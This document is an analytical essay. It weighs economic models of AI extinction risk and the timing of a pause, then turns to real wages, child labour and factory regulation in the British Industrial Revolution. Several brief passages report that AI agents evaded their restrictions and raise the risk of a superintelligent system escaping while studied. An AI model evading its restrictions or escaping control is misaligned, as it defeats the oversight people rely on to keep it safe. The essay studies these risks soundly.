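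How long that takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's welfare, they should continue for 40 years, by which time incomes would be 55 times as high and the accumulated chance of extinction would be one in three. If welfare instead levels off towards a ceiling, as economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with incomes 57% higher and an accumulated risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side falls to 5, and they should never use the AI.

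In Jones's second model, all the risk comes at the moment society adopts the AI. If welfare levels off as before, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth, and only 7.1% even for infinite income. But if the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%. This is because extra years of life do not lose their value as extra goods do, such as a second car that adds less to someone's welfare than the first. The case for hurrying therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth.

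Giving more weight to the future lowers the limit if AI brings only wealth, but raises it above 90% if AI brings infinite income and halves the death rate. The second result contrasts with the tiny threshold for a one-year delay because society in this model must adopt AI now or never. Refusing it therefore deprives every later generation of longer life, as a permanent ban would.

Jones acknowledges that he leaves out the main argument for a delay, which is that people could make AI safer in the meantime. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds a pause option to Jones's model. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden reported that a pause was best in some cases.

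A later paper by Jones, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. Jones values removing a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. A delay would also give up output in exchange for safety. At that valuation, a delay that cost a tenth of a year's output would break even if it lowered the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point.

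### Do people learn about harm by waiting or by using AI?

A delay makes people safer only if they learn something from it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume people learn simply as time passes. In their model, each industry can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be harmful. If so, it does more damage the more powerful it has become, and some industries cannot switch back to the old one.

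In their worked example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers that chance, which falls to about 8% after 20 years. If a disaster strikes, half of the industries using the technology cannot stop using it, and from then on it does damage worth between one and five times what they produce with it. The best plan in this example is to adopt the technology first in the industries where harm would be smallest and to reach full adoption after about 40 years.

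If the new technology improves faster, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years in the example. One reason is that a more powerful technology would do more damage. The other is that when benefits grow quickly, most of them lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small share. If the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster improvement should instead shorten the time to full adoption.

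Private companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. This is a stronger argument for regulating where companies use AI than for halting development, because the technology in their model keeps improving whether or not anyone adopts it.

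The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harm only by using the technology, so waiting teaches them nothing. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and that there is a 40% chance that it also does harm of 3 in each. Using it widely in the first period is worth 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2 on average. People then know whether the harm is real, and they stop if it is. There is a 60% chance that it isn't, in which case they gain another 1 in the second period, which adds 0.6 on average. The total is −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, so they should start at once, even though they expect to lose in the first period.

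If they cannot stop, the second period is also worth −0.2 and the total is −0.4, so they should not start. When the chance of harm is lower, Gans finds that limited use can be best, because it reveals problems while keeping the damage small.

Gans considers harms such as misinformation and job losses, and sets catastrophic risks aside. His argument is persuasive for harms that people can notice and undo, but it fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Smaller failures can still give a warning, and companies can see them without releasing a product. For example, OpenAI learned from running its agents, rather than from waiting or selling them to the public, that they could evade their restrictions.

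### When should superintelligence arrive?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people alive now. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it would then raise average remaining life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. If it raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33.3%.

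These limits are based on the assumption that people want as many years of life as possible on average. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. The limits are also not an argument against a temporary delay, which he models separately. In this model, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year while people keep dying of ordinary causes. The table shows how long people should wait in this model.

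| Risk at the start | 1% of remaining risk removed each year | 10% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

If safety research is very slow, waiting usually achieves too little to be worthwhile. If it is very fast, people need not wait long.

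The assumed death rate has a large effect on these figures, and it is too high for short delays. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years. That would be 200 million deaths a year, but his own daily figure comes to about 62 million, or less than 0.8% of people. If the starting risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, the risk falls by 2 percentage points in the first year. But in the model, 2.5% of people die during that year, and 80% of them would have survived a launch. Those deaths lower the average chance of survival by about 2 points, which roughly cancels the gain and leaves little reason to wait. At the real death rate, they would lower it by only about 0.6 points.

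Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the starting risk, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch. Putting in the real death rate raises the best delay in this example from eight months to about 11 years. The right answer is somewhat lower, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is still several years.

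Discounting later years of life also makes waiting more attractive. At 3% a year, the eight months in the table become 2.6 years. Including future generations would strengthen the case for waiting even more. Bostrom leaves them out here, but he showed in a 2003 paper that very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely.

Bostrom adds that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. This is true on average, though some of them may care about their grandchildren or think the risk is higher than Bostrom supposes. Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he finds the argument for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

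Bostrom also considers when to pause. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a superintelligent system but before they release it, since researchers could then study the system itself. He therefore favors reaching that stage quickly and pausing there, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his examples, the starting risk is 20%, research reduces it at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next year, and people should wait 1.3 years. These rates are assumptions, and the plan works only if developers can keep the system from escaping while they study it.

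He does not think his models justify any particular policy. The ways he says a pause might go wrong include a military exemption, an unintended permanent ban, and a sudden jump in AI's abilities when the pause ends.

### Would a pause end in a sudden jump?

If companies could not train larger models during a pause but chips kept improving, the companies could use much more computing power as soon as the pause ended. AI might then improve as much in months as it otherwise would have in years, leaving researchers no time to study the models in between. People in the field call this unused potential an overhang. It would reduce the benefit of a pause, and a large overhang could make pausing more dangerous than not pausing.

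After a three-year pause, the same money would buy 4 to 16 times as much computing power, based on figures from a commenter on the online essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"*. The commenter's own estimate is 64 times, which assumes three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last. But Nvidia released the two graphics cards behind the fourfold figure about two years apart, so three years would bring only one or two generations. Better algorithms could add to the increase. If the computation needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, in line with an estimate cited with the draft treaty, three years of research would be equivalent to having 27 times as much computing power.

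*Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies that a pause would slow all of this down. Companies would invest less in chips, research and data centres if they could not use them to train better models, and fewer people would enter the field. This is probably right about new investment, but companies would still want chips to run the models they already sell, and they could switch those chips to training after the pause. Expanding beyond their existing hardware would be harder. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that the hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre cost nearly $10 billion, and that nobody knows how much investors would gain from something a thousand times larger.

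*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports that the research group AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had built up an overhang and found none. This is only weak evidence against a jump, because governments have rarely held back a technology while its main input became cheaper.

One question in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* is whether a company that resumed training would return to its old rate of progress or catch up with where it would have been. That depends partly on how governments lift the limit. If they doubled the permitted computation every four months, companies would have to wait two years for a 64-fold increase. Companies could still apply better algorithms at once, which is one reason the draft treaty also restricts research. The danger of a sudden jump is therefore a good argument against a pause that ends on a fixed date with no rules to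 follow it, but a weaker one against a pause that gives way to licensing.

### Which of these numbers can anyone measure?

Governments count deaths and populations fairly well, but nobody can measure the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Jones calls his annual risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", yet he finds that society should use AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% and not at all if it is 2%. Acemoglu and Lensman chose 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts, who were giving opinions about something that has never happened.

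It is even harder to measure how much a year's delay would lower the risk. Detecting a change of 0.075 percentage points directly would require data from many thousands of civilisations that had built superintelligence. Researchers can count how often AI systems break their restrictions in tests, but they can't convert that count into a chance of extinction.

Trials of medicines that AI helps design may clarify what share of deaths AI could prevent, but they will not show what a much more capable system could do. How much to count future people is a moral question, so measurement cannot settle it.

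The calculation is still useful because some of its results hold even if the estimates are far off. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks a year of research would remove a tenth of it. A one-year delay would then lower the risk by one percentage point, which saves more expected lives than AI could have saved that year, even by preventing every death. The same person has much less reason to support a permanent ban. A ban could lower the risk by at most 10 points, and the deaths it allowed would cancel that gain if AI would otherwise have prevented only a tenth of all deaths.

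## Did workers gain or lose in the first decades of the Industrial Revolution?

People who compare AI with the early factories usually assume that industrialisation hurt workers at first and helped them later. By 1900 British workers were much better off than their great-grandparents in 1780. Economic historians disagree about how long the improvement took and how many people died before it reached them. Friedrich Engels, whose father part-owned a Manchester cotton mill, described the misery of English workers in a famous 1845 book. According to Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living*, the modern debate began with a 1949 paper by T. S. Ashton, who concluded that real wages rose after 1820.

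### How historians estimate wages

A real wage is the amount of goods a worker's pay will buy. To estimate it, historians collect pay rates from account books and official inquiries, average them across occupations, and divide by a price index. If pay rises by 20% and prices rise by 10%, the real wage rises by about 9%.

Each step involves choices. The price index depends on how much of a family's budget went on bread, which became very expensive during the wars with France, and how much went on cotton clothing, which became cheap. Many records give pay by the day, so researchers have to guess how many days people worked to estimate yearly income.

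Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) contains the best-known pessimistic estimate. After adjusting earnings for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns, he found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s.

In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared Feinstein's wage index with estimates of national output. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the earlier period after Engels, who witnessed it.

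In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) recalculated the growth of output per worker and got 38% instead of 46%. He also lists two more optimistic wage series, one by the economic historian Gregory Clark and one by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf. Humphries and Weisdorf's *Unreal wages?* (2019) uses the pay of workers hired for a whole year, which avoids having to guess the number of working days.

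| Estimate | Rise from 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real incomes, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |
| Output per worker, Crafts | 38% |

Wages grew about a third as much as output by Feinstein's estimate, and more than output by Clark's. Much of the difference comes from their price indices. Allen compared the two in *Pessimism Preserved* (2007) and judged that some of Clark's changes improved the index but many made it worse. Allen's own index, built from the best parts of both, came out much closer to Feinstein's. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the pay data of either optimistic series, so the lower figures are probably nearer the truth.

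Even Clark's figure amounts to only about 0.6% a year, and at that rate real wages would take 110 years to double.

Humphries and Weisdorf attribute the growth in incomes to an "Industrious Revolution", in which people worked more. Hans-Joachim Voth used court witnesses' accounts of what they had been doing at particular times to estimate that the working year grew by at least a fifth between the mid-eighteenth century and 1830. If someone's yearly income rose by 35% while their hours rose by 20%, their hourly earnings rose by only 12.5%.

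### Did the owners take the gains?

Allen thinks the owners of capital took most of the gains from industrialisation. He estimates that labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, while capital's share rose from 20% to more than 40%.

In his model, the new machines raised the demand for capital and therefore the rate of profit. Only people with property saved much, so profits paid for the next round of mills and machines. By the mid-nineteenth century Britain had accumulated enough capital to make full use of the new technology, and wages began to rise in line with output. The model implies that the pause in wage growth was part of how Britain industrialised, because higher wages early on would have left less money for investment.

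Crafts disputes that labour's share fell. He points out that workers' purchasing power depends on the prices of what they buy, such as bread and rent, while labour's share depends on the prices of what the country produces. Suppose pay rises by 10%, the prices of workers' purchases rise by 5%, and the prices of British products fall by 10%. Workers' pay then buys about 5% more of what they consume, but about 22% more of what Britain produces.

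Something like this happened, because cotton cloth and other exports became much cheaper. Using prices for everything Britain produced, Crafts finds that labour received 61% of national income in 1770 and 60% in 1860. The share going to profits rose from 17% to 31%, but almost all of this increase came from landowners, whose share fell from 22% to 8.5%. Foreign customers also gained, because the quantity of imports Britain could buy with a given quantity of exports fell by 44% between 1801 and 1840.

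Crafts's case seems stronger. His figures agree fairly well with most other estimates, including a later one of Allen's own, which puts labour's share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. But a stable share of national income did little to help families who had to pay more for rent and bread.

### Why did incomes grow so slowly?

There was little growth to share, according to Crafts. From 1770 to 1830, output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but early engines burned so much coal that few businesses could use them profitably. Between 1800 and 1830, steam added only about 0.02 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker. As late as 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of the workforce.

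Population was also growing much faster than before, at 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. Crafts cites estimates that the older economy could support growth of just under 0.5% a year without a fall in wages. By 1820 Britain had about 35% more people than it would have had at that rate. Crafts and a colleague had estimated that each extra 1% of population lowered wages by 0.7%. By that estimate, wages should have fallen by about a quarter. They rose by 11.6% instead, which left them roughly 50% higher than they would have been in the older economy with the same population.

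This is a good argument that industrialisation saved many people from becoming poorer. It may overstate the benefit, since industrial jobs probably allowed some couples to marry younger and have more children. Industrialisation would then have caused part of the population growth that put people at risk of becoming poorer.

Other historians blame the pause in wage growth on bad luck and bad policy. Poor harvests and the wars with France, which lasted with short breaks from 1793 to 1815, raised the price of food. The Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept it high until 1846. Allen suggests that these factors may have been incidental, because his model reproduces the path of wages without them. They are therefore not needed to explain the pause, but they could still have made it worse.

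By the end of the wars the government owed about twice the country's annual output. It paid the interest largely by taxing ordinary goods such as beer, sugar and tea, which lowered workers' living standards. Most of the interest went to British bondholders, so the debt mainly moved money from poorer people to richer ones.

### The handloom weavers

Workers can gain on average while a large group of them loses nearly everything. Cotton weavers are the best-documented example, and machines caused both their rise and much of their fall.

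Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn by hand took more than 50,000 hours in the early eighteenth century. By about 1795 it took 300 hours with a powered machine, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). Women all over England had earned money by spinning at home, and they lost this work, a loss that data on men's wages don't include.

The machines produced so much cheap yarn that merchants needed far more people to weave it. Weavers worked at home on handlooms, and at the height of the boom they could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. From 1793 to 1817 they earned on average about a third more than building labourers, judging by the calculations in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017).

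High pay made it worth replacing handloom weavers with machines. William Horrocks's power loom of 1802 passed the thread across the cloth only 35 times a minute, against 65 for a good handloom weaver, but women could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day at lower wages. Allen calculates that if weavers had earned no more than they did around 1770, a power loom would have needed twice the speed of Horrocks's to compete. Inventors might never have paid to develop one that fast.

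The next table combines Allen's counts with a weekly earnings series that Crafts uses, as do Acemoglu and Johnson. There were 240 old pence in a pound.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Cloth woven by power | Weekly earnings in pence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | None | None | 75 (in 1770) |
| 1806 | 184,000 | Hundreds | Almost none | 240 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% | 99 |
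| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% | 75 (in 1830) |

In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated how much food these earnings would buy. Around 1800 a weaver's weekly income would buy 100 pounds of flour, 142 of oatmeal, 826 of potatoes, or 55 of meat, an average of 281 pounds across the four foods. By 1818–1825 the average had fallen to 103 pounds. Some witnesses may have exaggerated, since weavers were asking Parliament for help, but observers with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline.

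The power loom cannot explain all of the fall in weavers' pay. By 1820 pay had fallen by 59%, although power looms were weaving only a tenth of the cloth. Plain weaving was easy to learn and needed little money to start, so the good years had attracted tens of thousands of newcomers, who then competed for work. Until 1824 the law also banned workers from joining together to demand higher pay. The power loom did more to prevent pay from recovering than to cause the fall. By the mid-1820s one boy minding two power looms could weave up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home.

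Many weavers kept going by working longer hours, perhaps 14 to 16 a day, six days a week. Some refused to give up their independence for the discipline of a factory, but most had few alternatives. Weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, and employers preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. Only 43,000 handloom weavers were left in 1850, and 10,000 in 1860.

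Other workers did much better. Building labourers' real wages rose steadily, and by the middle of the century they earned three or four times as much as the remaining handloom weavers. Between 1798 and 1846 the number of lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, grew from 253,000 to 649,000, though few middle-aged weavers can have moved into such jobs.

### Health in the new towns

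Higher pay in a town was partly compensation for the risk of living there. Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, and its housing grew much faster than its sewers. Acemoglu and Johnson cite a report that in some parts of the city 7,095 people shared 33 privies, or 215 people per privy.

In 1842 the reformer Edwin Chadwick reported that the average age at death in labourers' families was 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Manchester had more young families and so more small children at risk. Better estimates by the historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney show a serious decline in the large provincial towns, where life expectancy at birth fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s. In England as a whole, it had risen to about 40 by the 1820s but then hardly improved for several decades.

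Height is another measure, since children who are ill or underfed grow less. Military records suggest that men born around 1850 were shorter than men born in the 1820s, even though wages had risen. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the army took volunteers. When civilian wages rose, taller and healthier men had less reason to enlist, so recruits could have become shorter while the population did not. The death rates don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that wages overstate the improvement in workers' lives.

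### Children in mills and mines

Most accounts of child labour come from reformers or employers. *Childhood and Child Labour in the British Industrial Revolution* (Humphries, 2010) instead uses more than 600 autobiographies by working men. One of these men, Will Thorne, started work at six, turning a wheel for a rope-maker, and could not read or write until he was an adult.

Humphries finds that child labour increased between 1790 and 1850. Machines and the division of labour were partly responsible, because they created simple tasks that a child could do. Many children also went to work because their fathers had died or left, or because they had many brothers and sisters. Factories made child labour worse, but many working children never worked in one.

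Her sources have limits. Men who wrote their life stories were unusual, and none of the writers were women. The census is no better, since it seriously undercounts working children, according to Times Higher Education's review of *Childhood and Child Labour in the British Industrial Revolution*.

Children typically started work at ten and a half in the countryside and eleven and a half in towns, according to the history website Brewminate. Children in industrial districts started youngest. Witnesses told parliamentary inquiries in the early 1830s that children in cotton mills often worked 12 hours a day or more. Some joined broken threads and others crawled under moving machines to clean them, and many lost fingers or suffered worse injuries. An inquiry in 1842 found children of five and six in coal mines, sitting alone in the dark to open and close ventilation doors. In 1838, a flood at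 the Huskar colliery in Yorkshire drowned 26 children.

Pauper apprentices had the least protection. Parishes were responsible for orphans and the children of the very poor, and they saved money by sending them to mills, often far from anyone they knew. An apprentice usually had to work there until adulthood in return for food and lodging. Robert Blincoe was about seven when a London workhouse sent him to a mill near Nottingham in 1799. He lost part of a finger in a machine there, and later described years of hunger and beatings.

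Humphries writes in a summary for VoxEU that adults also used violence to drive child workers who were not apprentices. Some of the autobiographers believed that only the new labour laws had saved them from physical collapse. Others were dismayed when the laws stopped them from helping their families. Children's wages raised family income, so a family could appear to be getting richer because its eight-year-old had started work.

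### The people who grew the cotton

British wage series also leave out the enslaved people who grew most of the cotton, since they lived abroad and received no wages. Britain imported 26 million pounds of raw cotton a year in the early 1790s and 300 million in the early 1830s. Much of the early supply came from slave plantations in the Caribbean and Brazil. The American crop grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821, and by the late 1850s the United States supplied about three-quarters of Britain's cotton.

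The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Slaveholders and traders forced around a million of them to move to the new cotton lands of the Deep South, often separating them from their families. Acemoglu and Johnson complain that a standard history of the British cotton industry attributes the growing supply of cotton to responsive planters and the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds, without mentioning any of this.

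Historians disagree about how much British industrialisation depended on slavery. They also disagree about why the amount of cotton each enslaved person picked in a day roughly quadrupled between 1800 and 1860. Edward Baptist attributes the increase to systematic torture, while Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode attribute most of it to new varieties of cotton that were easier to pick. All three agree that the pickers did not benefit. Cheap clothing is one reason British real wages rose at all, and it was cheap partly because the people who grew the cotton were not paid.

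### What is still in dispute?

Optimists and pessimists about British wages disagree less than those labels suggest. Clark's series shows little or no increase until well into the 1810s, and Feinstein's and Allen's show little until the middle or late 1820s. All three show steady growth from the late 1830s. Even on Clark's figures, someone who started work at 15 in 1780 would have been about 50 before average wages rose much. According to Econlib, most economic historians agree that incomes became more unequal between 1790 and 1840, but not on how much. Historians still disagree about the size of the average gain and how much of the delay the machines themselves caused.

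The dispute now also figures in arguments about AI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours rapid innovation, objects in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* that activists use Engels' pause as a reason to slow AI down. It quotes a 1983 article by Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson, which found that workers gained even more after 1820 than optimists had claimed. Feinstein's estimates, published fifteen years later, were much lower. The foundation's claim that productivity grew slowly is better supported, because Crafts found the same. But slow productivity growth helps to explain why workers waited decades for higher wages, and is not evidence that the wait was short.

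## How were factories and their machines regulated, and did the laws work?

The argument from the factories depends on whether Parliament's laws worked, and the first ones hardly did. Parliament limited the hours of some mill children in 1802, paid nobody to enforce such limits until 1833, and was still closing gaps in the law in the 1850s. The table shows the five main Acts, with hours that exclude meals.

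| Act | Whom it protected | Main limits | Who enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Apprentices in textile mills | 12 hours a day, no night work, some schooling | Unpaid visitors chosen by local magistrates |
| 1819 | Children in cotton mills | No work under 9; 12 hours a day under 16 | Local magistrates |
| 1833 | Under-18s in most textile mills | No work under 9, except in silk; 9 hours a day and 48 a week under 13; 12 a day and 69 a week under 18 | Four government inspectors |
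| 1844 | The same, and women | 12 hours a day for women; six and a half for children, who could now start at 8; fences around machinery | The inspectors, with assistants who could enter mills |
| 1847 | Women, and young people aged 13 to 17 | 10 hours a day and 58 a week from May 1848 | The same inspectors |

None of the Acts limited the hours of adult men, though a mill could not easily run without the women and children who worked beside them.

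### Why the first two Acts failed

The 1802 Act limited working hours only for apprentices. Owners of the newer steam-powered mills mostly hired children who lived nearby with their parents, and those children could still work for any number of hours.

Robert Owen, who ran a large cotton mill at New Lanark in Scotland, drafted a much stronger bill in 1815. It would have created paid inspectors, set a minimum age of ten, and limited everyone under 18 to ten and a half hours a day in all the larger textile mills. According to Hutchins and Harrison's *A History of Factory Legislation* (1911), Parliament lowered the minimum age to nine, allowed twelve-hour days, and limited the law to cotton mills. It also left enforcement to magistrates, although sixteen years' experience had shown that this did not work.

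The 1819 Act had led to only two prosecutions by 1825. The magistrates who heard factory cases were unpaid, and some of them owned mills. Parliament did not bar mill owners and their fathers and sons from hearing these cases until 1825, and it added their brothers in 1831. Outsiders had no right to enter a mill, so the evidence had to come from people who worked there. An informer could receive half the fine, which came to £5 to £10, a large sum for a mill worker. But witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1832 that nobody who informed on an employer could find work in the district again.

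Many workers also did not want to complain. Adult spinners often hired and paid their own child assistants, and a spinner who sent them home early produced and earned less. In 70 Lancashire mills that a royal commission examined in 1833, workers rather than owners employed about half of the under-18s. Parents needed their children's wages, and from 1825 an employer was not liable if a parent had declared a child old enough to work. In 1825, an anonymous investigator found that a mill day in Manchester usually lasted 14 hours, including any meal breaks, and that children often spent those breaks cleaning the machines.

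### What four inspectors could do

Parliament acknowledged in the *Factories Act 1833* that people had evaded the earlier laws partly because no officer had a special duty to enforce them. The Act gave four inspectors the right to enter any mill while it was working, by day or night, and to question anyone there under oath. They could also make binding rules and try offenders themselves, as magistrates did. The history website The Peel Web notes that the idea of inspectors came from manufacturers who gave evidence to the royal commission.

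Four inspectors had to cover about 4,000 mills, or 1,000 each. An inspector who visited one mill every working day would have needed more than three years to see all of his mills once. The inspectors had assistants, who until 1844 could enter only the schoolroom, the office and other places where no manufacturing went on.

Fines ranged from £1 to £20, and an inspector or magistrate could go below £1 if the offence was not wilful or grossly negligent. An employer paid only one fine a day for each type of offence, however many children were involved. Someone who overworked 100 children on the same day therefore risked at most four shillings per child, and a £1 fine came to less than two and a half pence per child. Repeated offences counted as one until the employer had received written notice of a complaint. In Rochdale people called the usual fine the "sovereign remedy", after the gold coin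 worth £1, and paying it was often cheaper than obeying the law. However, A. E. Peacock, who studied the prosecutions between 1833 and 1855, found that the inspectors won most of them.

A child's age was hard to prove, since England did not register births until 1837. The Act relied on doctors to certify that a child had the "ordinary strength and appearance" of a nine-year-old, but dentists and cow-doctors signed certificates too. A boy in Glasgow collected certificates from one doctor after another and sold them for a shilling or two each. The inspectors responded by appointing their own doctors, who kept duplicates of the certificates and compared them with the children in the mills.

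The Act also required two hours of schooling a day for children under 13, but Parliament provided no money for schools. One inspector, Leonard Horner, found a class in a mill's coal-hole, where the stoker heard the children's lessons when he wasn't feeding the fire. Another time, he asked a schoolmaster to read out an attendance voucher, and the man admitted he could not read.

Horner thought that nine-tenths of mills were obeying the twelve-hour limit for older children by 1840. He was judging the results of his own work, but he gave a good reason why this limit was easier to enforce than the shorter one for younger children. A mill's rivals could see its lights when it ran late, but nobody outside could tell how long a particular ten-year-old had been working.

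Under-18s could legally work their twelve hours at any time between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night. Owners who wanted to evade the law gave them breaks at different times and moved them around the mill. If an inspector asked about a missing child, the manager could always reply that the child was resting.

The inspectors described these tricks in their reports, and Parliament adopted many of their suggestions in an 1844 Act. The Act required everyone it protected to take meals at the same time, and it counted their working day from when the first of them started work. Some owners then sent women and young people out for odd hours and called them back later, which a court ruled legal in 1850.

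Parliament responded the same year with the 1850 Act, which limited the work of women and young people to between six in the morning and six in the evening, or seven and seven in winter, with an hour and a half for meals. The Act lengthened the working week from 58 hours to 60, and many workers felt betrayed. They probably still gained from it, because an inspector now only had to check whether women were at work after six. In 1853 Parliament applied similar hours to children.

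Rules on machinery progressed less steadily. The 1844 Act required owners to fence off dangerous machinery and forbade women and children to clean it while it was moving. In 1855 a group of owners formed an association to resist such rules. The next year, a court ruled that owners had to fence even the spinning shafts above workers' heads, and the association persuaded Parliament to reverse the ruling. Owners then had to fence only the parts that women and children were likely to touch. An opponent of the change had described several deaths and lost limbs caused by shafts that were supposedly out of reach.

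### Did a mill's profit come from the last hour of work?

In 1837 the Oxford economist Nassau Senior published the best-known argument against a shorter working day. He imagined a mill whose owner had invested £80,000 in buildings and machinery and £20,000 in raw materials and wages. The mill sold £115,000 of goods a year and ran for eleven and a half hours a day on average. That is 23 half-hours, so each half-hour of the day produced £5,000 of goods over the year.

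Senior argued that the first 20 half-hours of the working day only replaced the owner's £100,000, the next one paid for wear to the buildings and machinery, and the last two produced the whole net profit of £10,000. He concluded that the profit would disappear if Parliament shortened the day by an hour.

When an MP used Senior's argument in Parliament in 1844, newspaper critics said that only a mill owner or Mr Senior would expect a mill to pay for itself in a year. Senior has a defence, because he wrote that the £20,000 for materials and wages came back to the owner about every two months. If the owner spent that £20,000 five times a year, we can read the resulting £100,000 as the year's bill for cotton and labour.

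However, the critics' other objection refutes the argument. A mill that runs for fewer hours uses less cotton, and its wage bill would also fall because most spinners were paid for what they produced.

| | 11½ hours | 10½ hours, Senior's method | 10½ hours, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | £115,000 | £105,000 | £105,000 |
| Materials and wages | £100,000 | £100,000 | £91,300 |
| Wear | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
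| Net profit | £10,000 | Nothing | £8,700 |

Profit falls by 13%, not 100%. If £30,000 of the yearly bill was wages and the owner kept paying them in full, profit would be about £6,100.

Senior made a similar mistake when he considered a longer working day. He claimed that an extra hour and a half would more than double the profit and require only £2,600 more for materials and wages. But the owner would have to spend that £2,600 five times a year. Sales would rise by £15,000 and costs by £13,000, so the owner would gain only about £2,000.

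The corrected figures still show a real loss for the owner, but they rest on Senior's assumption that people produce as much in their eleventh hour of work as in their first. Owen had evidence against that assumption. He told a parliamentary committee in 1816 that he had gradually cut the day at New Lanark from 14 hours to 12, including meals. Output had since risen every month, and he expected the yarn to be as cheap by the end of the year as it had been before the latest cut. He explained that less tired workers broke fewer threads and wasted less time when they started and stopped.

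Owen was campaigning for a shorter day, and he admitted that he had not yet recovered the whole loss. But later evidence supported him. In 1843 a government commission reported cases in which the last hour of a long day had produced a loss.

### Would the trade go abroad?

Regulation did not drive the cotton trade out of Britain or leave its workers destitute, although mill owners had warned since at least 1819 that it would do both. British mills used about 290 million pounds of raw cotton in 1833, 590 million in 1850 and nearly 1,100 million in 1860. Britain remained the world's largest exporter of cotton cloth until the 1930s.

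The growth in output refutes the owners' prediction that the trade would collapse. But machines were improving and Britain was opening its trade in the same years, so output might have grown even faster without the laws. Britain also had more than half of the world's cotton spindles around 1850, so it could afford a small increase in costs better than a country with close rivals.

The workers seem to have thought the shorter day was worth having. In 1848, after two years of unemployment and wage cuts, Horner questioned 10,270 men in the mills, and about 70% of them favoured the ten-hour day.

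### Why did some owners want to be regulated?

Charles Turner Thackrah, a doctor in Leeds, described in 1831 how competition lengthened the working day. Mill workers once had an hour for dinner. One large manufacturer with urgent orders asked workers to come back five minutes early, and other mills soon did the same. Five minutes became ten, and owners found that people could eat breakfast while they worked. These changes lowered prices, so an owner who restored the full hour would lose money. Thackrah thought that most owners he met were humane and that only a law could solve the problem.

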